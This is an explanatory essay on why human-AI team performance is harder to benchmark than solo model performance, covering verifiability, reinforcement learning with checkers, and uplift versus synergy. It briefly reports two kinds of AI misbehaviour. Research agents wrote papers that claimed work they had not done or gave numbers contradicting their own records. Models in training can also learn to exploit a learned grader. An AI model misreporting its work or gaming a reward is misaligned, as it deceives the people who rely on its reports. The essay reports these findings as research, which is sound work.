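# Why evaluating human-AI collaboration is harder than evaluating AI alone

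## Testing a model alone and testing it with a person

Researchers usually evaluate and compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most popular benchmarks test the model by itself, with nobody to explain the question, check the answer or ask for a second try. People who use these models at work often do all of that, so the quality of the result depends on them as well as on the model. Tests of a person and a model working together are rarer, and their results are harder to interpret.

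### What a benchmark consists of

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a test dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a common yardstick. The definition is adapted from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021). The test dataset is a collection of inputs, each paired with the desired output, that is distinct from the training data. The metric specifies how to tell success from failure and usually reduces the model's performance to a single number.

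A benchmark is also meant to measure something broader than performance on its own questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this the phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which means a program checks whether the model's answer is the same as the one in the key.

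A benchmark result is typically a percentage. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9 percent on it, according to *The Evolution of Agentic AI Evaluation*, a history of such tests. That figure is a solo score, which is a model's score on a set of tasks with no person taking part. If law students and doctors had answered the same questions with GPT-3's help, their joint result would have been a team score.

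Testing a model alone takes little labour once people have written the questions and the answer key. A program can then send the model the questions and compare its answers with the key with nobody present, and repeat the test for every new version. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

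The tests are also easy to repeat. Another laboratory can give the same model the same questions and use the same answer key. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs may differ, but researchers can address this by repeating the test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ran every test three times with different random seeds.

Exact matching suits tests of a model alone, and most benchmarks use it. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7 percent used nothing else. Human ratings contributed to the score in 13.0 percent, and another language model did at least some of the grading in 17.1 percent.

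A cheap, repeatable test may still lack validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large ones. Individual tasks can also be faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI agent audited 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, such as ambiguity and wrong reference answers, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the same models' average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by 9.9 percent.

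The choice of grader also affects validity. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government bodies) warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. They may then measure a stand-in for the ability they want to test.

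### Two requests about the same sales figures

How much a grader needs to know depends on the request. A regional manager with a spreadsheet of the quarter's sales might ask a language model to "add up this column of sales figures" or to "prepare a summary of this quarter's sales for the board".

The column holds three monthly totals, $412,000, $388,500 and $451,200, which add up to $1,251,700. A grader who has the figures and can add doesn't need to know who the manager is or why she wants the total. The manager can do little beyond pasting in the right column and checking the result on a calculator, and she can't improve a total that is already correct. The answer would be the same if the finance director or a stranger at another company asked for the sum of these numbers, so one answer key works for everyone.

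The summary is harder to grade. The spreadsheet shows a dip in the second month, and the grader has to decide whether that is the main news of the quarter or a footnote. The manager knows that a hotel chain postponed a large order by three weeks, which moved the sale into the third month, but the spreadsheet does not record this. She also knows that the board is about to vote on closing a warehouse, and that the last summary ran to five pages and hardly anyone read it. A grader would need all of this to judge which draft is better. Without it, the grader could check the totals and the spelling, but might well give full marks to a tidy draft that leads with the wrong story.

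Here the manager can mention the hotel chain, cut the opening paragraph, or realise on reading a first draft that she wants the board to think about the warehouse. The last of these is odd from a tester's point of view, because her aim only became clear to her during the exchange. The right result also depends on who is asking and when, even if the request is worded identically. The finance director may want the same quarter explained in terms of cash, a manager at another firm has a different board to face, and in three months the same manager will need something else.

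Such a request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information needed to tell a good result from a bad one. The manager and the model have to build up something close to what Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) call common ground in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. Common ground is the shared beliefs, assumptions and goals that let partners coordinate and repair misunderstandings.

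### What a person brings into the test

Someone who wants to know how well a model helps with board summaries could include a person in the test. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) use the term "centaur evaluation" for a test in which a person and an AI solve a task together. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe the change in question as a move from whether an AI can do a task instead of a person to how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with the AI. They would keep tests of AI alone, which they think answer a different question.

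When a person takes part, the score also depends on their skill at the task, here writing for a board, and their skill at working with a model. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted a statistical model to data with a sample size of 667 and found that the ability to work with an AI is distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at inferring and adapting to other people's perspectives did better with the AI but not alone. So an experimenter who matches two groups on their unaided results may still put the better collaborators in one group, and may then credit their advantage to the model that group used. Kulveit and colleagues single out skill at working with a model as a particularly important confounder, a hidden difference that distorts a comparison.

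Effort varies as well. A participant paid by the hour to summarise the sales of an invented company has less reason to read the draft closely than a manager who must defend it on Thursday. The project page for centaur evaluations, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, deals with part of this by counting resources. It writes the performance of a team as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

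where i is the model under test, K is the amount of text or computation the model may use, L is the number of minutes the person spends, and Y is the quality of the result. On this view a model has no single team score. It has one for each combination of K and L, and a model that does well with a person who has ten minutes to spare might do less well, relative to its rivals, with one who has two hours. Minutes are only a rough measure of effort, of course, since a bored participant and a careful one can both take ten.

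Evaluators also have to specify the interface, including what the person and the model can each see and do and how they submit their work. A manager who copies text out of a chat window and one who edits a shared document with the model are using the same model under different conditions. The team score therefore reflects the person, the model and the interface together.

In a solo test, every model gets the same input, fixed in advance, but in a conversation the person's second message depends on the model's first reply, and the third on everything so far. Two managers with the same spreadsheet may be discussing entirely different drafts after five minutes. Running the test again doesn't reproduce the conversation. The experimenter can restart the model as often as they like, but the same manager can't start over because she remembers her first attempt. Repeating a test with people therefore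 tends to require more people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that each round of recruitment involves ethics approval, finding participants, coordinating them and measuring what they do.

A team's score means little without a baseline. Suppose that managers with a model produce summaries worth 80 points out of 100. If the managers alone reach 78, the model has added almost nothing. If they reach 40, it has added a great deal. If the model alone reaches 85, the managers have made the summaries worse. Stanford Digital Economy Lab researchers therefore ask for scores for the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), the model alone, fᵢ(K, 0), and both together, fᵢ(K, L). Evaluators can then calculate uplift, the gain over the person alone, and synergy, the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. Kulveit and colleagues outline a first experiment of this kind, using real issues from open-source software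 projects. Some participants would work without AI and others with it, either in live exchange or by taking turns, and the AI would also attempt the issues alone.

The solo run can also be used to filter tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* starts most tasks with the model working alone with access to all the facts, and scores its teamwork only on the tasks it passes. The reason given is that a model that cannot do a task at all will also fail it in a team, and that failure is not evidence about its teamwork. However, this filter also removes any task that a team could do but the model alone could not.

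### The argument in four premises

The difference between the sum and the summary is the basis for the following general argument about what benchmarks can measure. Several groups have made parts of this argument.

1. A benchmark needs a rule that scores outputs cheaply and identically whoever asked. If scoring is expensive, developers cannot repeat it for each new model, and if the standard shifts with the person asking, two scores are not comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to hold criteria and graders constant for this reason. Ease of grading also belongs to the familiar recipe for reasoning benchmarks in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), alongside text-only tasks that take human experts several hours.

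2. The same rule supplies a training signal, so models learn to do such tasks alone. A developer can let a model attempt a problem many times, have the rule mark each attempt, and adjust the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute, connects the strength of models in mathematics and coding with how easily researchers can check solutions there. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verifiable success and performance on open-ended ones.

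3. Where a model alone is nearly always right, a person's contribution cannot show in the score. If the model gets 98 of 100 sums right, the best possible partner can add two points, while the standard error of such a score, the usual measure of its chance variation, is already about 1.4 points. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models from one another. Epoch AI gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the emblematic case.

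4. Where a person's contribution matters, the right result depends on that person's aims and situation and on the exchange, so no rule of the required kind exists. The board summary is meant to be typical here. The facts that would settle which draft is better are in the manager's head, or come up only as she and the model talk, and they are different for the next person who asks.

Valid measures are therefore scarce where collaboration matters most. If researchers build a benchmark from tasks like the sum, they will have a sound scoring rule, but a person will soon have nothing left to improve. Tasks like the summary give a person plenty to do, but there is no common rule for scoring the result. Some tasks may fall in between, with a firm answer key and a model that still makes enough mistakes for a partner to catch. According to the second premise, they don't stay there, because the answer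 key researchers use to score the collaboration is also what developers need to train the mistakes away.

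## Tasks with checkable answers: easy to score and easy to train on

The first premise is that a benchmark needs easy, uniform scoring. The second is that models soon learn to do alone whatever developers can score that way. Both depend on what makes an answer easy to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) lists conditions that make checking easy and generalizes the second premise into a rule about training AI.

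### What makes an answer easy to check

Wei, an AI researcher, starts from tasks that take much longer to do than to check. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some take longer to check. An editor can spend days fact-checking an article that someone wrote in an afternoon.

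Verifier's law, as Wei calls his rule, has two parts. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
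- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, where a simpler one would only pass or fail them.

An evaluator comparing models needs the first four. The fifth matters more in training, because when all of a model's attempts fail, training would benefit from identifying which came closest.

| | Sum | Program with unit tests | Proof written for a proof checker | Essay |
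|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes | For facts, but not for emphasis or style |
| Speed | Instant | Usually seconds or minutes | Usually seconds or minutes | As long as a careful reading takes |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with many readers |
| Low noise | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes | Readers disagree |
| Graded reward | No | Yes, the share of tests passed | No | Yes, readers can rank drafts |

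Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can miss errors that their author didn't think to test for. If the developer of an online shop forgets to test an empty basket, a program that crashes on empty baskets can still pass every test.

How easy a proof is to check depends largely on its form. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose, which experts have to check. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought thirty reviewers together for two days to grade five systems' solutions to ten problems.

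People can also make a task easier to check by writing tests for a program, or an answer key that makes a competition problem trivial to mark. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates these two cases. The model may be able to run the tests while it works, but only the examiner has the answer key. The difference matters to later users of the model, because someone with a new mathematics problem has no answer key and has to judge the solution some other way.

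### How developers train a model with a checker

The training method behind the second premise is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works as follows.

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, and the model writes several solutions, say eight. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
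3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the eight. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that text like the above-average solutions becomes more likely and text like the others becomes less likely.
4. The developer repeats this with many thousands of problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known in January 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek's version, the size of the adjustment for solution i depends on its advantage,

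Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are right.

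DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from a base model, without showing it any worked solutions. A program checked its mathematics answers against a key and ran its code against tests, and the model received rewards for correct results and for using the right format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. This is strong evidence for the second premise because it compares the same model before and after training. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model as the grader for these tasks because a model in training can learn to exploit such a grader's weaknesses without getting better at mathematics. It did use trained graders for writing and general conversation, where it had no answer key.

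The same answer-checking program can both score a benchmark and train a model. An evaluator averages its marks, and a developer uses them to adjust the model. Evaluators often keep their test questions secret, which prevents a model from learning those particular answers, but a developer can still write ten thousand similar questions and mark them with the same program.

Developers sometimes use the benchmark itself to improve a system. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify their own code. The system keeps agents according to their scores on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The scores guide changes to the software around a model, but not to its parameters.

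### How benchmark builders choose checkable items

Builders also make benchmarks more checkable by leaving things out, even in benchmarks of long conversations, where one might expect a lot of ambiguity. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and identified six recurring kinds of error. They then wrote new conversations to test models on, in which each task has a single answer that a reader can derive from the dialogue. They considered the original conversations "uncontrollable, non-reproducible, and entangled in cause".

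In one type of task, the user mentions early on that there is cat hair on the couch. More than forty turns later, the user asks for flowers for the home. Lilies are toxic to cats, so a reply that recommends them fails. The builders took the facts about toxicity from authoritative sources. They fixed the answer and the scoring criteria before adding the irrelevant turns, and rejected any added turn that would have changed the answer. The core criterion does not cover whether the user would like the flowers, which is a matter of taste.

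Ye and colleagues started with 1,340 candidate tasks and kept 209. They cut most heavily among tasks where the model has to work out what an expression such as "it" refers to, keeping 35 of 700. They excluded tasks with ambiguous correct answers, but also those that models already solved easily and those where every model failed in uninformative ways, so the 1,131 discarded tasks were not all ambiguous. They say they want the difficulty to come from keeping track of the conversation, not from underspecified tasks.

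Filtering happens even when human judgement is the answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers often disagree about this, so the raters discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the study kept only labels they had given with strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, another researcher would agree with the label an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

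The filtering is good practice for comparing models, because a wrong or arbitrary answer key would penalise good answers, and nobody could tell a weak model from an unlucky one. But it removes the pairs that divided experienced researchers, which may include some of the most interesting proposals. Kirgis and colleagues point out that automatic checking also limits tests to tasks where a metric chosen in advance can define success.

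### How quickly the scores rise

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98 percent. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reported that Astra had solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

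A claim of saturation can depend on the software around the model. OpenAI also announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning in interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent with the organisation's standard harness, the program that passes observations and notes to the model. Two evaluators can thus disagree widely about how much room for improvement is left on the same benchmark, even though no person takes part in either test.

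Task selection also affects these figures. Builders remove tasks that current models already solve, such as sums like the sales manager's, so a new benchmark starts with low scores almost by design. The later gains are real, but a series of benchmarks that all start low and then improve makes progress look more uniform than a random sample of checkable tasks would.

First Proof offers a more direct comparison, because its reviewers judged several qualities of the same solutions. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems in the October 2026 round, and Astra on its own solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Yet reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition. According to First Proof, citation had also improved substantially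 since earlier models.

One would expect this pattern if training on checkable answers improved correctness first. The comparison partly avoids a common problem, which is that a study's open-ended tasks may be harder than its checkable ones. Some of the problem remains because there is no common scale for the adequacy of a bibliography and the correctness of a proof. The reviewers also had to judge correctness in prose, so correctness here is objective but takes effort to check.

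### Is there a growing gap?

Kapoor and two colleagues claim that there is a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. They base this on rapid progress in evaluations where success can be verified and on the first results of their own open-ended tests. All three also co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues that reports those tests.

Those tests used the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on the six-point overall scale.

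The agents completed all the engineering without help. They proposed research directions close to those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. In a repeat run on one of the papers, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex software, had nearly all the same failures.

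A lack of feedback can't be the whole reason for the failure, because the agents had a rough checker and did not make good use of it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and carried on with the same approach.

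Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and that the reviewers, who knew an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own methods. Showing that the gap is growing would also require measuring both sides at least twice. The two papers provide only one measurement of the open-ended side, using models from around the middle of 2026.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished follow-up to their own research and a list of conditions that a paper on it must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because a paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. This supports the view that agents working alone were still far from being able to do open-ended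 research, though this too is a single measurement, and a paper that meets nine of ten conditions counts as a failure.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that the usual case for a lasting gap confuses being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. In one of his examples, a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, evaluators compare the scores that models and experts give each argument. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another example is a benchmark of realistic legal work, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent by November.

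Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He still expects progress, because the standard training techniques work on these tasks but take longer, and because models carry over some of what they learn from checkable tasks to others. His graphs include only tasks that someone has found a way to score. Within that limit, his evidence counts against the idea that models don't improve wherever checking is difficult. The two studies of research papers can only show the gap at one moment, and a steady lag of two years would also look like a wide gap at that moment.

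### Problems that are easy to check and still unsolved

Models can still fail at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as open mathematics problems with formal statements. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none.

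These tasks meet all of Wei's conditions except graded reward. Lean accepts only complete proofs, and a rejection gives little indication of how promising the attempt was. If all eight attempts at a conjecture fail, the training method above produces no reward differences for the model to learn from. A developer can train on easier problems first, but that only helps if the skills transfer to harder ones.

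The low score is also partly due to the choice of problems. Bloom selected them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty, and any problem that an AI had already solved by August could not be included. Public announcements of AI proofs have the opposite bias. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a broad range of new results from an internal model, released in October 2026 with Lean versions of proofs. Such results show that models can solve open problems, but they don't give a success rate, as the fixed list of 68 does.

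*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a second hard task with a numerical score. In this Epoch AI test, models try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The score is based on how much the new technique improves performance, so partial success counts. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the improvement from the human-made method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

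The problem here is probably speed and scale. A researcher has to train a model to find out whether a training technique works, and a developer can mark millions of short mathematics answers in the time a few such experiments take. So the task is objective and graded, but still poorly suited to the kind of training that improved DeepSeek's model. The task may also simply be hard, and the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

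### Open-ended skills with a measured outcome

Some tasks seem to depend on judgement but have results that anyone can check. Forecasters may reason in many ways, but their forecasts can be compared with what happens, and later tests often confirm or refute a doctor's diagnosis. Choosing experiments is similar, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) builds a benchmark around it.

They gave models eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

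The main measure is how much computing someone needs to reach a given result. If the expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. More exactly,

multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where s is the final score of whichever of the two did worse, and C is the computing time each needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

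The size of this progress depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring the computing used, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. They also note that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

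*TasteVal* deliberately uses tasks that are easy to verify, with a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute, so it isn't a counterexample to the gap between checkable and open-ended work. It also tested "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model could not see the score or learn how the evaluators would compute it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, but with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score visible.

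This small experiment tests the second premise more directly than most comparisons between benchmarks do, because the problems stay the same and only the feedback changes. It suggests that models rely on a clear score but can still make considerable progress without one. In almost every run, they built their own test sets as a substitute. The experiment also offers some evidence on whether the gap is growing. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on the normal tasks and about nine times as efficient on the messy ones, which gives no indication that the newer model had improved only where it could see the score.

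Measurable outcomes did not lead to fast progress on every task. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. The answers are exact, and anyone who runs the experiments can produce more of them. A simple rule for comparison predicted that the next score would equal the last one. The best models had closed about half the gap between that rule's error and the unavoidable error from random variation. At the rate of improvement since GPT-4 Turbo, they would not close 90 percent of the gap until October 2030.

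*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, looked at both choosing questions and designing studies in political economy, using the published work of a leading political scientist for comparison. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A grader can judge a study design by whether it answers the stated question. The value of the question depends more on what other researchers know and care about, much as the value of the manager's summary depends on her board.

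*TasteVal* also does not measure how well people and AI work together. The experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI, so their results are a baseline for people alone. Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, but an expert who knew when to repeat an experiment might still have improved on the model's solo results.

### How far the second premise holds

Verifier's law is too strong if taken literally. Its prediction covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and nobody knows in advance whether an unsolved conjecture is one of them. If AI fails to solve it, a defender can always reply that the conjecture is impossible for now, or that AI will solve it later. The claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability is easier to test, and it fits the evidence loosely. Models have improved slowly at predicting the outcomes of experiments, which can be scored against a precise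 key, and quickly at legal tasks that take much more effort to mark.

Tasks with checkable answers tend to be easier to train on, but not always. Training with a checker works well when the model already succeeds some of the time, each attempt takes little time and compute, and developers can produce many similar problems. School and competition mathematics meets all of these requirements. However, models often can't solve open conjectures even occasionally, and each test of a new training technique takes a lot of time and compute. Developers progress more slowly without a checker, but they can still use human preferences, rubrics or skills the model learned on other tasks.

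Selection explains part of the apparent pattern. Benchmark builders remove ambiguous items before publishing, so most long records of improvement are for tasks with clear answers, and few comparable records exist for other tasks. But selection can't explain why R1-Zero improved so much between two tests on the same competition. It also doesn't easily explain why the same solutions in First Proof were stronger on correctness than on exposition.

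The weaker premise leaves more room for testing people and models together than the original argument did. FrontierMath Tier 4 had definite answers, and models made many mistakes on it for over a year. Open research problems still combine checkable answers with frequent model errors. A human partner has less to add as the model's solo score rises, so researchers who want to study teams on such tasks have to do so before the next few models arrive or keep finding harder problems.

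## What it means for a person and a model to do better together

According to the third premise, a person's contribution cannot show in the score where a model alone is nearly always right. Whether this is true depends on what the person and model together are compared with. Many experiments have found that a person with a model does much better than the same person without it, but still worse than the model alone.

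### Uplift and synergy

Let h be the score of people working alone, a the solo score of the model and t the team score, each as the share of correct answers. Uplift, synergy and the team's gain over the model are then:

- uplift = t − h
- gain over the model = t − a
- synergy = t − max(h, a)

Here max(h, a) means the larger of h and a, so synergy always equals the smaller of the other two differences.

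Suppose people alone answer 60 percent of a set of questions correctly (h = 0.60), the model alone answers 80 percent (a = 0.80), and people with the model answer 78 percent (t = 0.78). Uplift is 0.18, a large improvement for an employer whose staff used to work without AI. But the gain over the model and synergy are both −0.02. The employer would have got two more correct answers per hundred by sending the questions straight to the model.

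The right measure depends on whether the model could be used alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that uplift, which they call human augmentation, is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor has to sign every diagnosis, the hospital can't run the model alone, so it mainly needs to know whether its doctors do better with the model. Where the model could safely do the whole job, uplift is not a reason to keep a person involved.

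Researchers cannot calculate synergy without both solo scores. If they measure only the people alone (h = 0.60) and the team (t = 0.78), synergy could be 0.18, −0.02 or −0.17, depending on whether the model would have scored 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95 alone. Similarly, if they measure only the model alone (0.80) and the team (0.85), the team seems to do better together, but synergy is −0.05 if the people would have scored 0.90 alone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore excluded every study that did not report all three scores.

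### How little room a strong model leaves

No team can get more than all the answers right, so t is at most 1. Subtracting the better solo score from both sides gives a ceiling:

synergy ≤ 1 − max(h, a)

If a model scores 0.80 alone and people score less, a team can beat the model by at most 0.20. If the model scores 0.98, the limit is 0.02. Uplift, the team's gain over the person alone, is limited to 1 − h, where h is the person's score alone, and this limit does not shrink as models improve. But people who score 0.60 alone could reach an uplift of 0.38 just by copying the answers of a model that scores 0.98, so a large uplift is weak evidence that the person contributed anything.

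When a model alone scores nearly perfectly on a test, a person working with it can barely raise the score but can still lower it by many points. The test can therefore show whether people make the results worse.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested ways of combining people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They excluded a set of short factual questions because the model alone answered 98.3 percent of them correctly, which left little room for improvement.

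Small improvements are also expensive to detect. Suppose an evaluator compares two groups of independent answers, one from the model alone and one from teams. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true scores. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

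If the model scores 0.60 and its partners correct half of its errors, the team scores 0.80. The two variance terms are 0.24 and 0.16, the squared difference is 0.04, and n is about 78. If the model scores 0.97 and its partners again correct half of its errors, the team scores 0.985. The variance terms fall to 0.0291 and 0.0148, but the squared difference falls much further, to 0.000225, so n rises to about 1,530. The second experiment needs almost twenty times as many answers, even though the partners correct the same share of errors.

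More generally, if the model's error rate is e and people working with it halve that rate, the formula reduces to about 7.85 × (6/e − 5). Each time developers halve a strong model's error rate, evaluators need roughly twice as many answers to show that people working with the model can halve it again.

Both numbers assume independent answers, but experimenters usually collect several from each person, and a careful participant tends to be careful throughout. If each person gives m answers with correlation r between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 78 answers become about 149 and the 1,530 become about 2,910. Evaluators can reduce these numbers somewhat by comparing the team with the model question by question, but if the model is almost always right, they still have to collect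 answers until it has made enough mistakes.

### How teams have scored in experiments

The ceiling matters less if teams rarely come near it. Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, of 106 experiments that met their criteria. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons between teams and their members. The researchers put the different measures on one scale using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

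On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). So the typical result looked like the worked example above, with clear uplift and slightly negative synergy.

The average combines two kinds of task. Synergy was −0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This fits the argument that people matter more in work like the board summary than in work like the sum. However, the creation result depends on how researchers scored open-ended work, and the fourth premise gives reason to doubt those scores.

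Synergy was also positive (+0.46) where people were better alone than the AI, and negative (−0.54) where the AI was better. If a team's score always fell between those of its members, synergy would be negative in both cases, so the positive result must have another explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks.

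| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

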